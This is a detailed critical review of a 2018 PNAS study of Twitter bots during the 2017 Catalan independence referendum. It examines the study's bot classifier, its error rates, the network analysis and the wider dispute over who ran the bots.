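# Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico on Twitter bots in the 2017 Catalan referendum

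## The Catalan vote on Twitter and what the paper claimed

In 2018 the network researchers Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico published *Bots increase exposure to negative and inflammatory content in online social systems* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. They studied automated Twitter accounts during the 2017 Catalan independence referendum and concluded that these accounts operated from the edge of the network, targeted influential people, and exposed independence supporters to inflammatory material.

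Catalonia is an autonomous region in north-eastern Spain with its own parliament. On 6 September 2017 that parliament voted to hold a referendum on independence, and a day later Spain's Constitutional Court suspended it at the Spanish government's request. The Catalan government went ahead with the referendum. On 20 September the Civil Guard, a national police force, raided Catalan government offices and arrested 14 senior officials. On voting day, 1 October, national police raided polling stations and used force to stop people voting. The Catalan health service later counted 1,066 injured civilians, though the early figures were disputed. Yes took 92% of the valid votes on a turnout of 43%. Parties opposed to independence had asked their supporters to stay at home, so the 92% doesn't measure support for independence among Catalans as a whole.

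Much of the argument took place on Twitter, since renamed X. To retweet is to share someone else's post. A mention names another account in a post, and a reply answers a particular post. In 2017 a verified account was one that Twitter had confirmed as authentic and of public interest; politicians, journalists and newspapers typically had one. A social bot is an account run wholly or partly by software. Some bots only retweet whatever a chosen account posts, and a bot isn't necessarily deceptive or political.

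Massimo Stella and Manlio De Domenico worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, Italy. Stella had previously studied how networks of words shape children's early vocabulary, and the Catalan paper similarly treats hashtags as networks of associated ideas. Emilio Ferrara, at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, had already published research on bots in two elections.

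One was the 2016 US presidential race. Bessi and Ferrara (2016), in *Social Bots Distort the 2016 US Presidential Election Online Discussion*, attributed about a fifth of the Twitter conversation about the election to bots. USC Viterbi, the University of Southern California's engineering school, reported that bots produced 3.8 million of the 20 million tweets from five weeks of the campaign and made up 400,000 of the 2.8 million users, or nearly 15%.

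The other was the French presidential election of May 2017, for which Ferrara (2017) collected nearly 17 million tweets. Ferrara focused on MacronLeaks, a campaign to spread emails and documents from Emmanuel Macron's team just before the vote. Only about 2% of the tweets were part of it, and Ferrara attributed its lack of success to its audience, who were mostly foreigners with an existing interest in the American alt-right. Some of the accounts had supported Donald Trump in 2016, become inactive that November, and then resumed posting for MacronLeaks. Ferrara suspected that there was a black market in reusable political bots. The existing detection tool could not process two million users, so Ferrara built a faster bot classifier, a statistical model that labels each account as bot or human. The Catalan study drew on that approach.

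### What they collected

Stella and colleagues gathered posts from 22 September to 3 October 2017 that contained any of seven hashtags (topic labels that begin with #) about the referendum. They used Twitter's Search API, which let programs request posts that matched given terms. Ferrara had explained this choice in the French study. The Search API was supposed to return every matching post, whereas Twitter's streaming service supplied a sample with known biases. The method still misses people who discussed the referendum without using any of the hashtags, as well as the first three weeks of September, including the day of the police raids.

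Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico give two different sizes for their dataset. In the abstract they report nearly 4 million posts by almost 1 million users, but in the methods section they report about 3.6 million posts by 523,000 users. Rounding can explain the difference in posts but not the difference in users. The smaller number of users is probably the right one to use. Elsewhere in the paper they refer to more than 300,000 human users and label nearly one user in three a bot, which is consistent with a total of around half a million. If there were a million users, well over 600,000 would be human. The discrepancy doesn't overturn any of the findings, but the larger total is in the abstract, which is the part most people read.

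### From preprint to PNAS

On 20 February 2018 Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico posted *Bots sustain and inflate striking opposition in online social systems* as a preprint, before any journal had reviewed it. PNAS received the manuscript a week later and approved it on 19 October, with the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg as editor. The journal published it online on 20 November and in its 4 December issue.

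The title and the end of the abstract changed between the preprint and the PNAS version. In both versions, bots act from the periphery and target influential humans in both groups. In the preprint, they do so while "mostly bombarding Independentists with negative and violent contents", resulting in instability in "this online society". In the PNAS version, which omits "mostly", the bots increase Independentists' "exposure to negative and inflammatory narratives" and are "exacerbating social conflict online". A call for countermeasures also replaces a closing sentence about the "potential dangerous influence" of political bots.

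The published wording is firmer than the preprint's and makes a different kind of claim. "Striking opposition" describes two opposing camps in a network, which researchers can look for in a record of who retweeted whom. Exposure means what users saw, which researchers have to infer because a dataset of posts and reshares records only what people sent.

### The claims

The paper's argument depends on dividing users into two camps. Stella and colleagues split the most strongly connected part of the network into two groups of about 6,300 users each, with as few links as possible between them. They used hashtags to identify one group as supporters of independence, whom they called Independentists. They labelled the other group Constitutionalists largely by elimination. Because it lacked the pro-independence associations and there were only two groups, they assumed it was made up of opponents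 and other non-supporters. They made five claims about these camps and the bots in and around them.

1. Bots were numerous. Nearly one in three users was a bot, and bots produced 23.6% of all posts and 38.8% of replies.
2. They acted from the periphery. Humans were on average 1.8 times as central as bots by PageRank, a measure of an account's importance that gives more weight to links from accounts that are themselves important.
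3. They targeted influential humans in both camps. The people who received the most interactions from other humans also tended to receive the most from bots, and the authors read this as strategy.
4. They fed Independentists inflammatory content. In posts from this camp, hashtags about freedom and independence appeared alongside others about fighting, dictatorship, police violence and shame on the Spanish government, and the authors traced the negative associations to bots.
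5. They worsened conflict online. The abstract has this as a plain finding. In the results section the authors are more careful and write that bots had "the potential to exacerbate social conflict online".

The other four claims depend on the first, because they would not accurately describe bots if the classifier had mislabelled many enthusiastic humans. The proportion of bots in the first claim is also roughly double the share of users that Bessi and Ferrara had earlier found in the US election. The Catalan conversation may have attracted twice the density of bots. But the classifier could also have mislabelled ordinary people during a short, intense burst of activity, when many of them were retweeting far more than usual.

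### The argument over who ran the bots

When the preprint appeared, people had been arguing publicly for five months about bots and Catalonia. They disagreed about who owned the bots and which side the bots were on.

The allegations of Russian interference began in late September 2017, when the Madrid newspaper El País published a long report that Russia had turned its disinformation network on Catalonia. *#ElectionWatch* (2017), by DFRLab, a research group that tracks online disinformation, sorted the report into four allegations: that the Russian state broadcaster RT was slanting its Spanish coverage in favour of independence; that Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, had become the crisis's main international agitator; that bots, some of them Russian, were amplifying tweets by Assange and by Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor; and that pro-Kremlin websites were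 spreading false stories.

The evidence on bots was thin. El País claimed "definitive proof", in a passage quoted by The Week's *Russia is reportedly meddling in Spanish politics now*, because Catalonia had started to appear among the regular topics of 600 pro-Kremlin accounts monitored by a tool called Hamilton 68. But those accounts included real ones as well as false ones, so their interest in Catalonia could not by itself show automation. El País also pointed to how fast Assange's tweets spread, and DFRLab's own check gave the newspaper some support. Retweets of an Assange post supporting Catalan self-determination peaked about a minute after it went out and then fell away, whereas sharing of a post that spreads naturally tends to build up first. DFRLab concluded that bots had done a significant part of the early sharing. Its researchers also found some individual accounts that were plainly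 Russian political bots, though these were a minority among many apparently Catalan and American accounts, both bot and human.

The Elcano Royal Institute, a Madrid think tank, went further than El País. In its *The ‘combination’*, the analyst Mira Milosevich-Juaristi described a Russian information operation that used trolls, bots and sockpuppets (false online identities), and cited a 2,000% rise in Russian digital activity about Catalonia during September. She argued that such a complex operation needed the Russian government's support. According to DW's *Spain warns EU of Russian meddling in Catalonia* (2017), the Spanish government told its European partners in November that a disinformation campaign appeared to come from Russia, but stopped short of blaming the Kremlin outright.

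Catalan media had objected from the start. In September, the Catalan news site El Nacional pointed out that El País had relied on a simple online tool to show that 59% of Assange's followers were fake, and that the same tool rated 44% of El País's own followers as fake. As a counterexample, El Nacional cited an 11 September post from an account with no biography, which linked to an article in the Spanish newspaper ABC, hostile to the independence cause. The post drew almost 16,000 retweets, more than Assange's, but only 76 likes. Two analytics companies, Websays and Sibilare, traced its spread to a group of accounts from Brazil to Indonesia that behaved in an automated, coordinated way. The companies also saw suspicious activity in the wider conversation, but not enough evidence to attribute it to one side alone.

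Both parties then took the matter to the British Parliament, where a House of Commons committee was investigating fake news. Three Spanish witnesses appeared on 19 December, according to the transcript, the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017). David Alandete, the managing editor of El País, told the committee that probably 70% to 80% of the accounts that retweeted the Russian outlets' material were bots. Ian Lucas, a Labour MP, then asked each witness whether the Russian government had tried to interfere with the outcome. Milosevich-Juaristi answered no, and added that Russia had not sought any particular result. Francisco de Borja Lasheras, of the European Council on Foreign Relations, answered "we do not know". Alandete had evidence only that Russian state-funded broadcasters had spread propaganda that helped the independence side.

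M. C. McGrath, who founded a non-profit that helps journalists and human rights groups analyse online data, sent the committee a rebuttal of this testimony. In *Written evidence submitted by M C McGrath*, McGrath warned that accusations of fake news are themselves often based on "exaggerations, inaccurate data, and sloppy analysis". The figure for Assange's fake followers came from a scan in February 2014, three years before the account had tweeted anything, as El Nacional reported when the committee published the evidence in April 2018. McGrath also accused the Spanish witnesses of ignoring bots on the other side. According to Rolandi (2018), in *Report refutes Spanish claims of Catalan ‘fake news’*, the submission described a botnet of some 15,000 automated accounts, under common control, that had spread messages against independence. One of McGrath's examples was the same ABC tweet that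 El Nacional had used. McGrath reasoned much as El País had about Assange, that bots were probably behind a pattern of sharing that looked unnatural. In both cases, the pattern is decent evidence of automation but poor evidence of who was paying for it.

The committee still sided with the Spanish witnesses. Its interim report of July 2018, which TBC Archives reproduces as *Foreign interference in British and Catalan referenda*, stated that Russia had "provoked conflict" within Spain during the campaign. The report's five paragraphs on Catalonia repeat Alandete's figure of 70% to 80% and do not mention McGrath.

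Stella and colleagues do not identify who ran the bots, whether Russian, Spanish or Catalan, and could hardly have done so from their data. Samantha Bradshaw, who studied political bots at Oxford, told the same Commons committee that outside researchers cannot trace an account to an internet address and that only the platforms hold such records. The paper also cannot be used to settle the dispute over the two best-known examples, because Assange's appeal dates from 15 September and the ABC tweet from 11 September, both before the collection began. The posts it describes as bots spreading anger at the Spanish state among independence supporters could have come from Catalan activists with scheduling software, or from people the classifier mistook for bots, even though this account may sound closer to El País's story than to McGrath's.

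Leaving aside who owned the bots, there are roughly three views of their role. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico hold that bots were numerous, chose influential targets and made the conflict worse. Critics of bot research doubt that the kind of classifier the paper used can tell bots from very active humans, and so doubt that many of the accounts were bots. Other researchers, including De Domenico in a 2021 study of the same referendum, accept that bots were present but find them much less prominent than verified accounts.

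## Were the accounts really bots?

Half a million accounts are too many to examine by hand, so Stella and colleagues ran them through a classifier modelled on the one Ferrara had built for the French election and spot-checked the results.

### How the classifier worked

*Disinformation and Social Bot Operations* (Ferrara, 2017) lists all ten facts about an account that the classifier uses. Five are counts: posts, followers, accounts followed, posts liked, and appearances on lists compiled by other users. The other five are whether the profile still has its default settings, whether location data is available, whether the profile has the default image, whether the account is verified, and whether it is private.

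Ferrara's earlier work suggested that political bots tend to keep the default profile and follow many accounts but attract few followers. They also tend to lack location data, which people's phones often record. None of the ten facts concerns what an account said about the referendum or to whom, so a person with a bare profile and few followers can look much like a bot. Ferrara took verified status as proof of a human owner, so a newspaper's verified account would probably be classified as human even if software posted all its headlines.

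The model is a logistic regression. It multiplies each fact by a weight, adds the results into a score $z$, and converts the score into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Accounts with a high enough probability are labelled bots. Ferrara fitted the weights to two collections of accounts that other researchers had already labelled, one associated with Botometer, then the best-known bot detection tool, and one from a team led by Stefano Cresci. A more complex model was slightly more accurate (93% against 92%), but logistic regression ran more than ten times faster.

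Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico (2018) give two reasons in their *Supplementary Information* for not using Botometer. It had to request recent data on each account from Twitter, whose limits made it impractical to check more than a few thousand, and it could not score accounts that had since disappeared. The passage comes almost word for word from the French study, including its references to "over 2 million users" and deleted MacronLeaks accounts. It therefore doesn't show how many Catalan accounts had disappeared, but 523,000 users were still far too many for Botometer.

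Stella and colleagues report the classifier's precision and recall on test data. When it labeled an account a bot, it was right 92% of the time (precision), and it identified 99% of the bots (recall). For humans, precision was 98% and recall 88%, so it mistook 12% of the humans for bots.

Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico took the flagged accounts' high share of all replies, 38.8%, as a sign that bots preferred targeted responses, but replies were a small part of what bots did. Of the interactions bots directed at humans, 74% were retweets and 25% were mentions, which leaves about 1% for replies.

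If a third of the users wrote less than a quarter of the posts, the flagged accounts posted only about 60% as much per account as the others, which also looks odd. In the US election study, the supposed bots posted more per account than everyone else. So if the Catalan classifier did mislabel many people, they are at least as likely to be occasional users with sparse profiles as the most tireless campaigners.

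### What the error rates imply

Precision depends on how common bots are, so the 92% figure would not hold for the referendum accounts even if the classifier worked as well on them as on the test data. The four reported figures are consistent only if about 58% of the test accounts were bots. In a population with a larger share of humans, the same 12% error rate on humans would mislabel more of them as bots for every real bot detected.

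The paper does not make the following correction, but its published rates are enough to do so, on the assumption that they carried over to Catalonia. Let $b$ be the true share of bots. The classifier flags 99% of bots and 12% of humans, so

$$\text{share flagged} = 0.99b + 0.12(1-b).$$

If a third of users were flagged, $b$ is about 25%. Of roughly 174,000 flagged accounts, some 47,000, or 27%, would belong to people.

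That still leaves many bots. If there were no bots, a classifier with a 12% error rate would have flagged 12% of users, not one in three. Either the classifier found real bots or it made far more mistakes than on the test data. The table shows how much the estimate depends on the error rate, with the share flagged held at one third and recall for bots at 99%.

| Humans mislabelled as bots | True share of bots | Humans among flagged accounts |
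| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 30% | 10% |
| 12% (the reported rate) | 25% | 27% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% |
| 30% | 5% | 86% |

Correcting for bots that the classifier missed would raise the estimate. If it caught only 60% of bots and still mislabelled 12% of humans as bots, the true share of bots would be 44%.

The correction matters much more in the core network, the 12,000 or so closely connected users on whom the paper bases its claims about targeting. There the classifier flagged 18% of the Independentists and 12% of the Constitutionalists. The same equation gives about 7% bots among the Independentists and none among the Constitutionalists, and about three in five of the flagged Independentists would be human. I wouldn't take "none" literally, because people who retweet and talk to each other may have fuller profiles than the average user, in which case the classifier would have made fewer mistakes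 among them. But the classifier would flag 12% of a group with no bots, so that figure alone is no evidence that the Constitutionalist camp contained any.

Other researchers have since compared their results with the paper's figures. *Social bots spoil activist sentiment without eroding engagement*, a 2024 study of the climate movement Extinction Rebellion on Twitter, found more bot activity than in Catalonia, where 19% of interactions went from bots to humans. It is hard to say whether the difference comes from actual bot activity or from the classifiers without knowing how often each study mislabelled people.

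### The case against Botometer

The two most detailed critiques of bot detection in social science both tested Botometer, which the Catalan paper did not use, and neither cites the Catalan paper.

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, collected daily Botometer scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The accounts included American and German politicians, openly declared bots in English and German, and some of Botometer's own training examples. Most should have been easy to classify. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser reweighted the sample so that 15% of accounts were bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a strict cut-off that another study had used. They found that 41% of the accounts above the cut-off were human, and that about 80% of the bots fell below it. When they used German politicians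 as the humans, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. Scores also varied enough over time that 27% of the newly collected bots fell on both sides of the cut-off during the three months.

Gallwitz and Kreil tested Botometer on the Twitter accounts of members of the US Congress in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022). In April 2018 it rated 47% of them as bots at the usual cut-off. By May 2019 the figure was 0.4%, possibly because Botometer's developers had added those accounts to the training data as examples of humans.

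Gallwitz and Kreil also inspected flagged accounts from two settings that were more realistic. The first sample was 109 followers of German political parties. All were people, and more than a fifth had tweeted only once. The second was 121 accounts from a published study of tweets about vaccines, whose authors had shared their list of bots. Of these, 116 were people, including doctors and public health researchers, and showed no sign of automation. The other five were harmless automated accounts. Gallwitz and Kreil concluded that they had found no social bots, which they defined as automated accounts that pose as people to manipulate opinion. The five would count as bots under Stella and colleagues' broader definition, which includes any account controlled by software.

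The vaccine sample is the closer parallel to Catalonia, because both studies included only accounts that had posted about the topic. But its 96% error rate doesn't necessarily apply to a different classifier. The result for Congress is even less applicable. Politicians typically had verified accounts, and Ferrara's model used verification as a sign of a human, so it would probably have classified most of them correctly. The Catalan labels also wouldn't have drifted from day to day, because the model used account data saved with the posts.

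It is less clear whether language was a problem. Ferrara's model does not use the text of posts, so the wording of Catalan or Spanish posts can't affect its results. But Rauchfleisch and Kaiser found that Botometer's language-independent score was also less accurate on the German accounts, which suggests that leaving out the text is not enough to make a classifier equally accurate everywhere.

Two of the objections apply directly to the Catalan paper. Gallwitz and Kreil argue that a classifier always contains an assumption about how common bots are, so using its labels to measure how common they are is circular. A model trained on a sample in which more than half the accounts are bots will tend to label an uncertain account a bot. Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that readers should ignore claims about bots that come without a list of accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser more mildly recommend that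 researchers share account IDs, which Twitter's rules allowed, and check a substantial sample by hand. Stella and colleagues did some checks by hand, but they do not mention a public list of accounts, so outsiders cannot repeat those checks.

### Training data and new accounts

The objection about training labels may be the most serious one for the Catalan paper. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (2023), Hays, Schutzman and colleagues examined the datasets that researchers use to build and test bot detectors. Cresci's team released one of these datasets in 2017, and Ferrara probably used it. Its bots include accounts that promoted a candidate for mayor of Rome and accounts that advertised products on Amazon. Its human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and a classifier could separate the two groups with 98% accuracy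 by checking whether an account had used the word "earthquake".

Ferrara's model didn't use the text of posts, so it can't have learned that trick. But the example shows that a classifier can score very well on a collection without having learned much about bots in general. Testing it on accounts held back from the same collection won't reveal the problem, because those accounts share the same quirks. Ferrara tested the French classifier this way, splitting the labelled accounts into ten parts and repeatedly training on nine and testing on the tenth.

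Hays and colleagues ran a harder test, training a model on all but one of ten collections and testing it on the one left out. The model used the numbers of followers, accounts followed, posts and list appearances, which are four of Ferrara's ten facts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on bots and on humans, which would be 50% for guessing. The model scored between 52% and 62% on seven of the ten collections. It scored between 77% and 84% on the other three, which shared accounts or collection methods with the training data. These results are a good reason to doubt that the 12% error rate held for Catalan and Spanish users in a political crisis, although the study did not test the Catalan classifier, which used six more facts.

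Bot detectors also commonly miss bots in new data. Botometer's developers acknowledged in *Detection of Novel Social Bots* (2020) that recall drops sharply when bots differ from the training examples. The true share of bots in the referendum conversation could therefore be higher or lower than the corrected 25%. De Domenico's 2021 study of the same referendum counted about four in ten accounts as bots, but such a count can't show whether the individual labels were right.

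### The defence of bot research

Cresci, Yang and colleagues answered the critics in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023, last revised July 2025). They have a stake in the argument because Cresci's team compiled one of the collections that Ferrara used, and Kai-Cheng Yang and another co-author, Filippo Menczer, worked on Botometer.

They object that politicians are a poor test of how a detector treats ordinary users, because media teams often run politicians' accounts. They also accuse Gallwitz and Kreil of changing the definition of a bot. Many detectors count any partly automated account as a bot, whereas Gallwitz and Kreil counted people who cross-posted through other apps as human. This complaint is fair, but Gallwitz and Kreil describe eight such accounts among the 109 party followers, and relabelling all eight would still leave the large majority as false positives.

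Cresci and colleagues' broader objection is that the critics tested a narrow set of tools and then condemned a whole field. Hays and colleagues looked only at supervised detectors, which learn from labelled accounts, and not at methods that search for groups of accounts behaving alike. Cresci and colleagues also point to studies whose findings later matched the platforms' removals of malicious accounts. I think they are right that bot research as a whole is not worthless. But the Catalan classifier is a supervised detector that judges accounts one at a time, and they call this type's trouble with new data well known.

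The two sides disagree less on this question than their tone suggests. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem" and that accuracy on held-back data is only a proxy for accuracy in real use. They recommend checking a sample of labels by hand, testing different cut-offs, publishing the labels, and using graded scores instead of a bot-or-human label. They list the Catalan paper among the studies that attributed a prominent role to bots in spreading problematic content, and De Domenico's 2021 study among those that found the opposite.

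Newer work has not solved this problem. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, reports that detectors do well on the data they were built from and worse on data they have not seen, citing, among other evidence, a comparison across 20 public datasets. In *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe the same weakness and try to reduce it by using a language model to turn profiles and past posts into standard descriptions. They then train their detector to ignore features that only reveal which dataset an account came from. After training on 13 older datasets, the detector outperformed the rival methods they tested on two later ones.

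Researchers could in principle recheck the 2017 accounts with a better bot detector, or by manually reviewing a random sample of the flagged ones. Either method would need the original data. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and many of the accounts may no longer exist, so a recheck now depends largely on what data Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico have kept.

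## Did bots single out influential people?

Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico use a pattern of links in a small part of their data to argue that the bots chose whom to interact with. Even if every bot label were correct, the pattern could have a simpler explanation, which is that bots and people both retweeted accounts that were already popular.

### The core network and its two halves

A single retweet is weak evidence of a relationship between two users. Stella and colleagues wanted to isolate strong ties without picking an arbitrary minimum number of retweets, so they kept a link only where one user had retweeted another and had also mentioned or replied to them during the 12 days. This left a core network of about 12,000 users (roughly 2% of those in the dataset) and about 16,000 links. An account's in-degree is the number of links it receives, which roughly measures how much attention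 it got from others. The average was about 1.3, so most users in the core received very few links.

The filter also lowers the share of accounts flagged as bots. That share is about half as high in the core as in the whole dataset, perhaps because a bot that only retweets creates no links in the core.

To divide the core into camps, Stella and colleagues ignored the direction of the links and used a standard method based on the Fiedler vector. Let $A$ be a matrix with a 1 wherever two users share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be a diagonal matrix that lists how many links each user has. The Laplacian is

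$$L = D - A,$$

and the Fiedler vector is its eigenvector for the smallest non-zero eigenvalue. It gives each user $i$ a number $x_i$, chosen to make

$$\sum_{\text{linked pairs}} (x_i - x_j)^2$$

as small as possible, on the conditions that the numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to one. Linked users therefore tend to get similar numbers. Users with positive numbers go into one group and users with negative numbers into the other, and few links cross between the groups.

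The numbers add up to zero but are not all zero, so some are positive and some are negative. The sign rule therefore splits any connected network into two groups, whether or not it contains two camps. For example, four people in a chain, each linked only to the next, get the numbers 0.65, 0.27, −0.27 and −0.65, so the rule cuts the chain in the middle.

Stella and colleagues found that their split had higher modularity, a measure of how far links fall within groups instead of between them, than random splits did. That is good evidence that the division isn't arbitrary. But the check didn't compare two groups with three or more, and labelling the Constitutionalists by elimination works only if there are exactly two groups.

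Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico (2019), in *Influence of augmented humans in online interactions during voting events*, built the same kind of core network for Italy's 2018 general election. The Fiedler split had a modularity of 0.45. A method that chooses the number of groups for itself found eight main ones, with a modularity of 0.81. Five of the eight corresponded to parties or party alliances, two to news media, and one to a single user surrounded by bots. (Randomly rewired networks scored 0.30 and 0.69 on the same two measures, so neither score means much without that comparison.)

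A yes-or-no referendum is more likely than a multi-party election to split people into two camps. But the Catalan hashtags included Catalonia's English and Italian names, so the Constitutionalist group may well contain foreign journalists and onlookers who took no side.

### How peripheral were the bots?

The claim that bots acted from the periphery comes from PageRank. Imagine someone who moves from account to account, following a random link 85% of the time and otherwise jumping to an account picked at random. An account's PageRank is the probability of finding that person there. Leaving aside accounts that send no links, the formula is

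$$PR(i) = \frac{0.15}{N} + 0.85\sum_{j \to i}\frac{PR(j)}{k_j},$$

where $N$ is the number of accounts, the sum covers the accounts that link to $i$, and $k_j$ is the number of links that account $j$ sends.

Stella and colleagues report an average PageRank of $8.1 \times 10^{-4}$ for humans and $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ for bots, a ratio of about 1.8. Both averages look ten times too large, because PageRank scores add up to one and the average over 12,000 accounts should be about $0.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The most likely explanation is an error in the exponent, which would affect both numbers equally and leave the ratio unchanged.

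In this network, "acting from the periphery" means only that other users seldom retweeted or mentioned the bots, which is also true of most people on Twitter. It doesn't describe a tactic. The ratio is also a poor guide to the typical human, because a few politicians and newspapers with very high scores can raise the human average.

### Bots and the most popular people

The evidence for targeting is a correlation. For each human in the network, Stella and colleagues counted the links from bots and the links from other humans, then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of people who are in the same order in both rankings minus the share who are in opposite orders, so it equals 1 when the rankings agree completely and is around 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.62, which would mean the rankings agreed on 81% of pairs if there were no ties.

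People who were popular with humans were usually also popular with bots. In their preprint, Stella and colleagues called this result, together with a comparison against randomised networks, "significant evidence for a strategic targeting of social interactions". In the PNAS version, they say more cautiously that it supports the hypothesis, but they still state in the summary at the front that bots "target mainly human influencers".

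A made-up example shows why the correlation can't prove that the bots had a strategy. In it, five people receive 100, 40, 10, 4 and 1 links from humans, and there are two kinds of bot.

| Person | Links from humans | Links from bots that copy popular choices | Links from bots that spread their attention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 2 |
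| E | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Tau is 1 for both kinds of bot. The copying bots only share what is already popular, and they give person A 65% of their links, the same share as humans do. The other bots give A only 33%, so they favour the most popular person much less than humans do, but tau is still 1 because it depends only on the order. To establish that bots singled out influential people, the paper would have to show that hubs, the accounts with very high in-degree, got a larger share of the bots' attention than of the humans'. It does not report that comparison.

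In the same analysis, humans also tended to interact with the most connected bots. That correlation (a tau of 0.75) was stronger than the 0.62 for bots interacting with humans, but Stella and colleagues do not conclude that people were strategically targeting bots. If many of the flagged accounts in the core were really people, as the classifier's error rates suggest, the 0.62 also partly reflects humans interacting with other humans.

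Most of the bots' interactions with humans were retweets. A retweet passes a person's words on to the retweeter's followers and gives that person nothing new to read, except perhaps a notification. In most of these interactions, the influential person was therefore the source of the message. Amplifying influential people in this way may well matter, but it is different from bombarding them. Stella and colleagues accept part of this in the PNAS version, where they write that bots "promote human-generated content from hubs, rather than automated tweets". Mentions can put new material in front of someone, but software that shares news articles may also routinely name the newspaper.

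### What the null model held fixed

Stella and colleagues tested the correlation against a null model, a set of randomised networks that show what would happen by chance. The correlation disappeared in these networks, and they took this as support for strategic targeting. Whether it does support this depends on what the randomisation kept the same. In the main text, they say only that it preserved "the empirical degree distribution".

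Perhaps every account kept its in-degree while the links came from randomly chosen accounts. In the example with the copying bots, the five people receive 120, 48, 12, 5 and 1 links in total, and a sixth of all links come from bots. If the senders are shuffled, the expected numbers of bot links are 20, 8, 2, 0.8 and 0.2, which is almost exactly the original column. Popular people receive more of every kind of link, so some correlation should survive. It might be weak in a network as sparse as the Catalan core, where an account with a single link can have it from a bot or a human but not both, though it would still be surprising if the correlation disappeared completely.

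The randomisation may instead have shuffled bot links and human links separately. This would remove the correlation by construction, because accounts popular with humans would be no more likely than others to be popular with bots. Finding the correlation in the real data would then show that bots did not pick people at random, but bots that copied humans would produce the same result. In their study of the Italian election, Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico used a null model that kept each account's degree, but they used it to test how divided the network was rather than whether bots targeted particular people.

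A study of another Italian debate comes closer to the test the Catalan claim needs. In *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019) collected about 1.1 million tweets on migration from North Africa, posted by 127,000 accounts in early 2019. Their null model held fixed the number of original tweets and the number of retweets each user posted, and the number of retweets each message received. They then kept only the links between authors and retweeters that these counts could not explain.

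This filter reduced the share of accounts that were bots from about 7% in the full data to about 2.5%. But the strongest hubs still had more bots than expected among the accounts retweeting them, and a group of hubs with similar politics shared many of the same bots. Ordinary popularity doesn't explain this well. Caldarelli and colleagues provide decent evidence that bots can concentrate on particular influential accounts, although they studied a different country and used a different classifier.

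It is still unclear whether the bots chose the influential people, because some of those people, or their supporters, may have run the bots that promoted them. Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico don't consider this possibility in their 2018 paper, but a study of the Italian election suggests it. In the Italian data, Stella, Cristoforetti and De Domenico found a user with fewer than 100 followers whose post drew more retweets than any other. In the core network, this user interacted with 2,700 bots and 55 humans. The researchers interpret such cases as people using bots to increase their own influence. They identified 1,010 "augmented humans" of this kind, defined as people with at least three links in the core, at least half of them to bots. Meeting this definition doesn't prove that a person controlled the bots.

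### The "100 times" figure

Stella and colleagues found that humans in the Independentist group directed almost 100 times more interactions to bots than humans in the Constitutionalist group did. They suggest that bots therefore had more influence among Independentists.

The University of Southern California's press release, *Bots actually target and pursue individual influencers* (2018), misstates this finding. It says that bots specifically targeted influencers who supported independence, who then "became over 100 times more likely to engage with them". The paper's comparison covers all humans in each camp, not only influencers, and measures a difference between two groups rather than a change in anyone's behaviour. The core network combines all 12 days of interactions, so it cannot show that people engaged with bots more after bots had approached them. The press release also claims that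 the influencers did not know bots were targeting them, but the paper describes no survey or interviews that could establish this.

The original ratio is fragile too. Within each group, human-to-human interactions were the most frequent kind, followed by bot-to-human ones. If the ratio counts links in the core network, links from humans to bots can therefore make up at most a third of the 16,000 among Independentists, and would number fewer than 60 among Constitutionalists. Because the Constitutionalist number is so small, mislabelling one popular Independentist activist as a bot could change the ratio a great deal.

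### The 2021 study of verified accounts

De Domenico returned to the referendum with Sandra González-Bailón, a communication researcher at the University of Pennsylvania. In *Bots are less central than verified accounts during contentious political events* (2021), they studied how visible different kinds of account were during the referendum and the Yellow Vest protests in France in late 2018. Their Catalan data covered about 630,000 accounts from mid-September to early October 2017.

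Stella, Ferrara and De Domenico divided accounts into three categories. About four in ten accounts behaved like bots and were unverified, and the researchers labelled these "bots". Another 2,958, or about 0.5%, behaved like bots but were verified by Twitter. They labelled these "media", although the category included politicians and other public figures as well as journalists and news organisations. They counted all other accounts as human.

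González-Bailón and De Domenico then measured how many retweets each category received. They repeatedly reshuffled the category labels among the accounts, keeping the network fixed, to see what chance would produce. Media accounts received far more retweets than in the reshuffled versions, and humans received fewer. Bots made more retweets than expected but did not receive significantly more.

Famous accounts have more followers, which could explain why they were more central. The researchers ran regressions that controlled for how many followers each account had, how many accounts it followed and how many retweets it made. Verified media accounts were still much more central, while bots were only slightly more central than humans. A separate analysis of individual messages, which also adjusted for how positive or negative the wording was, found that messages from media accounts got the most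 retweets, then those from bots, then those from humans.

Verified media accounts had this lead per account, but they were so few that together they produced only a small fraction of the messages and attracted a small fraction of the retweets. In total, bots produced more content and interacted with more people.

González-Bailón and De Domenico also examined whether bots had distorted which news outlets people saw. They obtained estimates of the share of Spain's online population that visited each of 149 news sites, and found Twitter accounts in their data for 73 of them. An outlet's web audience was a poor predictor of how often Twitter users retweeted it during the referendum. Outlets that ranked higher on Twitter than on the web were retweeted by more bots, but also by more humans. When the researchers measured bots as a share of each outlet's retweeters, the association disappeared.

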